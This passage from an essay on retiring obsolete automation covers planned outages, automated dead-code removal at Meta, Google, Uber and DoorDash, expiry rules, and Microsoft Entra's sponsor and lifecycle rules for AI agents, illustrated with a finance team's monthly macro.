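Google's engineers don't describe such a fund for software. They use the comparison to argue that programmers should design systems with removal in mind, which they say rarely happens because companies reward people for launching new products. They encourage teams to ask how easily users could move to a replacement and how to replace the system one part at a time. If the analyst had kept the matching separate from the list's formatting, the new accounting system could have taken over the matching without disturbing any workbook that reads the list.

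### Planned outages

A team removing a system may not find all of its users by searching for them. Google's teams therefore often plan and announce increasingly long outages in the weeks or months before a shutdown. When an outage breaks something, the team learns of a user it had missed and can still turn the system back on.

The macro runs only once a month, so an outage has to fall on the day the list is due.

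1. In March, announce that the list will end in July, and name a person to contact.
2. In April, send the list two hours late and note who complains.
3. Help those people find what they need in the new accounting system.
4. In May, send the list two days late.
5. In June, don't send it unless somebody asks for it.
6. In July, switch off the macro, or postpone the date if new users are still turning up.

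The team could also rename the file to see which workbooks can no longer find it. Google's engineers occasionally do something similar with names inside their code that other teams aren't supposed to use.

Suppose these outages reveal four in five hidden dependencies early enough that each takes only 10 hours to fix. The chance of a 400-hour disruption then falls from 5% to 1%, and the expected disruption falls from 20 hours to 4.4, including the 10-hour repairs. A nervous manager might also worry less about blame, since her colleagues would have had several chances to object.

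Outages often miss rare uses. If a job runs once a year and nobody knows when, a one-week outage has about a 2% chance of catching it. Separate outages of one, two, four and eight weeks cover 15 weeks of the year but would still miss it about 71% of the time. The finance team's plan would miss somebody who uses the list only for the annual accounts in January. To cover that use, the team could run an outage in January or keep a working copy of the macro for a year after the shutdown.

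Some users may not notice an outage that affects them. If May's list doesn't arrive, the forecasting team's workbook might reuse April's total, and the forecast would look normal. Google's engineers say that outages often uncover unknown dependencies, but they don't say how many remain hidden.

### Removing what nobody uses

Code normally stays unless somebody decides to remove it. A few large software companies have partly reversed this with programs that look for unused code, prepare the deletion and send it to an engineer for approval. Checking a proposed deletion takes much less time than starting a removal project.

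*Dead Code Removal at Meta* (Shackleton, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF), which checks which parts of the code refer to one another and which parts run. SCARF then sends engineers a proposed deletion with a description of the analysis showing that the code is dead, according to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023).

SCARF also deletes unused data and guides engineers through shutting down whole products. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) gives Moments, a photo-sharing app, as an example. Keeping people's data after a product has closed can violate their expectations of privacy, which gives Meta a reason to do this work that a finance team may lack.

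Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports that SCARF removed petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in one year, across 12.8 million data types in 21 storage systems. It also reports that Meta deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years. But a sentence from the research paper, which yegor256 quotes in the lecture slides *Dead Code*, seems to put 104 million deleted lines in the last year alone, so the yearly rate is uncertain.

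Google has a similar project called Sensenmann. Norman (2023) reported on Google's testing blog that the project submitted more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. If an engineer took ten minutes to review each deletion, 1,000 deletions would require about 167 hours a week, or the full-time work of about four people. Automatic removal therefore still needs staff time, although it spreads the work across many engineers.

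Uber built a tool called Piranha to delete the code left behind by old feature flags. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* recommends removing such code because developers have to read around it and keep testing it, and because an error in the system that controls the flags could make it run again. At Knight Capital, reusing an old flag made old code run again.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an account of similar work at the delivery company DoorDash, reports that Piranha prepared deletions for 1,381 stale flags at Uber. This figure counts proposals, so it doesn't show how much code engineers agreed to delete. Piranha's fixed rules didn't suit DoorDash's code, partly because removing one flag could involve changes to several files and their tests, so DoorDash used AI agents instead.

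These tools work best on shared code, which other programs would have to call. If none do, the tools can often establish that the code is safe to delete. Norman points out that complete programs are harder, such as one that somebody wrote to move data once and no longer needs. As long as that program stays, the shared code it uses appears to be needed too.

Checking whether anyone reads the output might work better for an obsolete macro that still runs every month. If the finance team saved the macro's list in a folder that recorded every visit, three months without a visit would be a good reason to ask whether anyone needed the list. But the folder would also record a visit whenever a workbook opened the list automatically, even if nobody had looked at that workbook for years.

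Companies can also reward people for removing automation, which might help offset the lack of credit for preventive work. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) mentions counting code improvement in performance reviews and displaying people's progress with badges. However, people may then pick the easiest deletions. The paper argues that engineers who restructure old code should concentrate on risky code that changes often, because rarely used code may be easier to fix but matters less. Likewise, rewarding people by the number of lines deleted would favour removing a large, harmless macro over a small one that contains a stored password.

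### Expiry unless somebody renews

A company could give every scheduled task an end date, perhaps a year away, and ask the owner shortly beforehand whether to renew the task. If nobody answered, the task would stop. Keeping a task running would then require a decision, as stopping one does now.

Microsoft Entra, a service that manages accounts and permissions, has a similar rule for AI agents. It can give an agent a bundle of access rights with an end date. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor, the person accountable for the agent. The sponsor can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on the end date.

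This rule could cut the company's repair agent off from the ledger, but it doesn't cover the scheduled task that starts the macro, so somebody would still have to remove that task.

Microsoft has also worked on rules that cover the agent itself. In May 2026 a Microsoft employee told a customer online that companies could require people to review their agents periodically, but had to handle the reviews manually for now. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview feature that periodically prompts people to reconfirm their agents and can act if they don't.

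Another preview policy on Entradiff's list deals with inactive agents. If an administrator turns it on, it notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that works only on the annual accounts would be disabled long before its next job, though the company would have a year to restore it before deletion. The policy would never disable an obsolete agent that runs every month.

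An expiry rule can also switch off useful automation. Suppose a company has 100 macros, of which 20 are obsolete and waste 24 hours a year each, or 480 hours in total. Each year, four of the 80 useful macros lapse because the renewal message reaches someone on holiday. If fixing each lapse takes 40 hours, the company loses 160 hours a year, and the rule could be worthwhile. If each takes 400 hours, the company loses 1,600, far more than the 480 it could save by stopping every obsolete macro.

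The rule therefore needs a grace period and a quick way to turn automation back on. Entradiff notes that an agent's sponsor can disable it, but only a technical owner or an administrator can re-enable it. A sponsor who knows this may hesitate to switch off an agent she only suspects is obsolete.

If renewal is a nuisance, people may build automation where the rule doesn't apply. Microsoft warns that blocking all agent accounts could push teams toward other kinds of account that are harder to see. Similarly, an analyst who resents the yearly renewal message could run her macro from her own laptop.

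People can also get used to renewing automation without thinking. In the earlier calculation, with a repair agent fixing most breakdowns, it took an average of about nine years before anyone asked whether the macro was still needed. Adding a yearly renewal shortens that wait to about 20 months if half of the renewals lead somebody to ask. If people click "renew" out of habit and only one renewal in 20 leads to the question, the wait is still more than six years.

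A renewal form could ask who used the list last month instead of offering only a button. Answering would take longer, so the company might reserve the question for automation with access to money or personal data. No measured results support any of these versions, and people at Google habitually ignored repeated warnings, which suggests that some renewals would be careless.

### Who takes over when the owner leaves

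A renewal message achieves little if it goes to someone who has left. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked organizations how they manage their AI agents. Its report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (April 2026), suggests that companies pay more attention to setting up agents than to retiring them.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Review agents' permissions | 68% |
| Document clearly what each agent is for | 59% |
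| Have a formal process for decommissioning agents | 21% |
| Highly confident that they fully retire agents | 19% |

Token Security, which sells software for managing the accounts of agents and other programs, commissioned the survey and had an interest in showing that companies need help. The answers also raise doubts about how well respondents know their own systems. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82% had discovered unapproved ones in the past year, so at least half must have given both answers. The unapproved agents turned up most often in internal automation, where someone might add one to an office macro.

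According to the survey, 65% of organizations had experienced at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The survey also found that formal decommissioning processes are rare, but the published findings don't show whether organizations with one had fewer incidents.

Microsoft requires every agent account in Entra to have at least one sponsor, a business representative who decides on the agent's access and retirement. The sponsor has no technical administrative access, so a separate technical owner looks after the agent's setup and passwords. This split could suit the macro, because a finance manager can judge whether anyone needs the list even if she can't read the code.

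Microsoft's overview says that if a sponsor leaves the organization, the role passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But its other instructions make this less certain, because they list the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to the company's procedure for departing staff. The reference for that task says the departing person must have a manager on record. A company would do well to test the transfer before relying on it.

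The new sponsor may not know about the job. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless a company sets up notifications, agents pass to the manager without notice and keep running with the same permissions. The company's records would show a responsible person for every agent, but some of those people would not know they were responsible.

A notification solves only part of this problem. A manager who knows that she is the sponsor may still not understand what the agent does, and she now has a reason to fear blame if she switches it off. She could also switch off an agent that is still needed, like the managers at the Finnish accounting firm who withdrew a program without realizing how much it did.

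In a better handover, the analyst would explain the macro to her successor, who would then run one planned outage while she was still there to answer questions. He would learn who uses the list and how to stop the macro, and she could tell him why it skips one subsidiary.

This takes time, and an automatic transfer doesn't provide any. If a manager inherits 40 agents and can spare an hour a month for them, she has 18 minutes a year for each.
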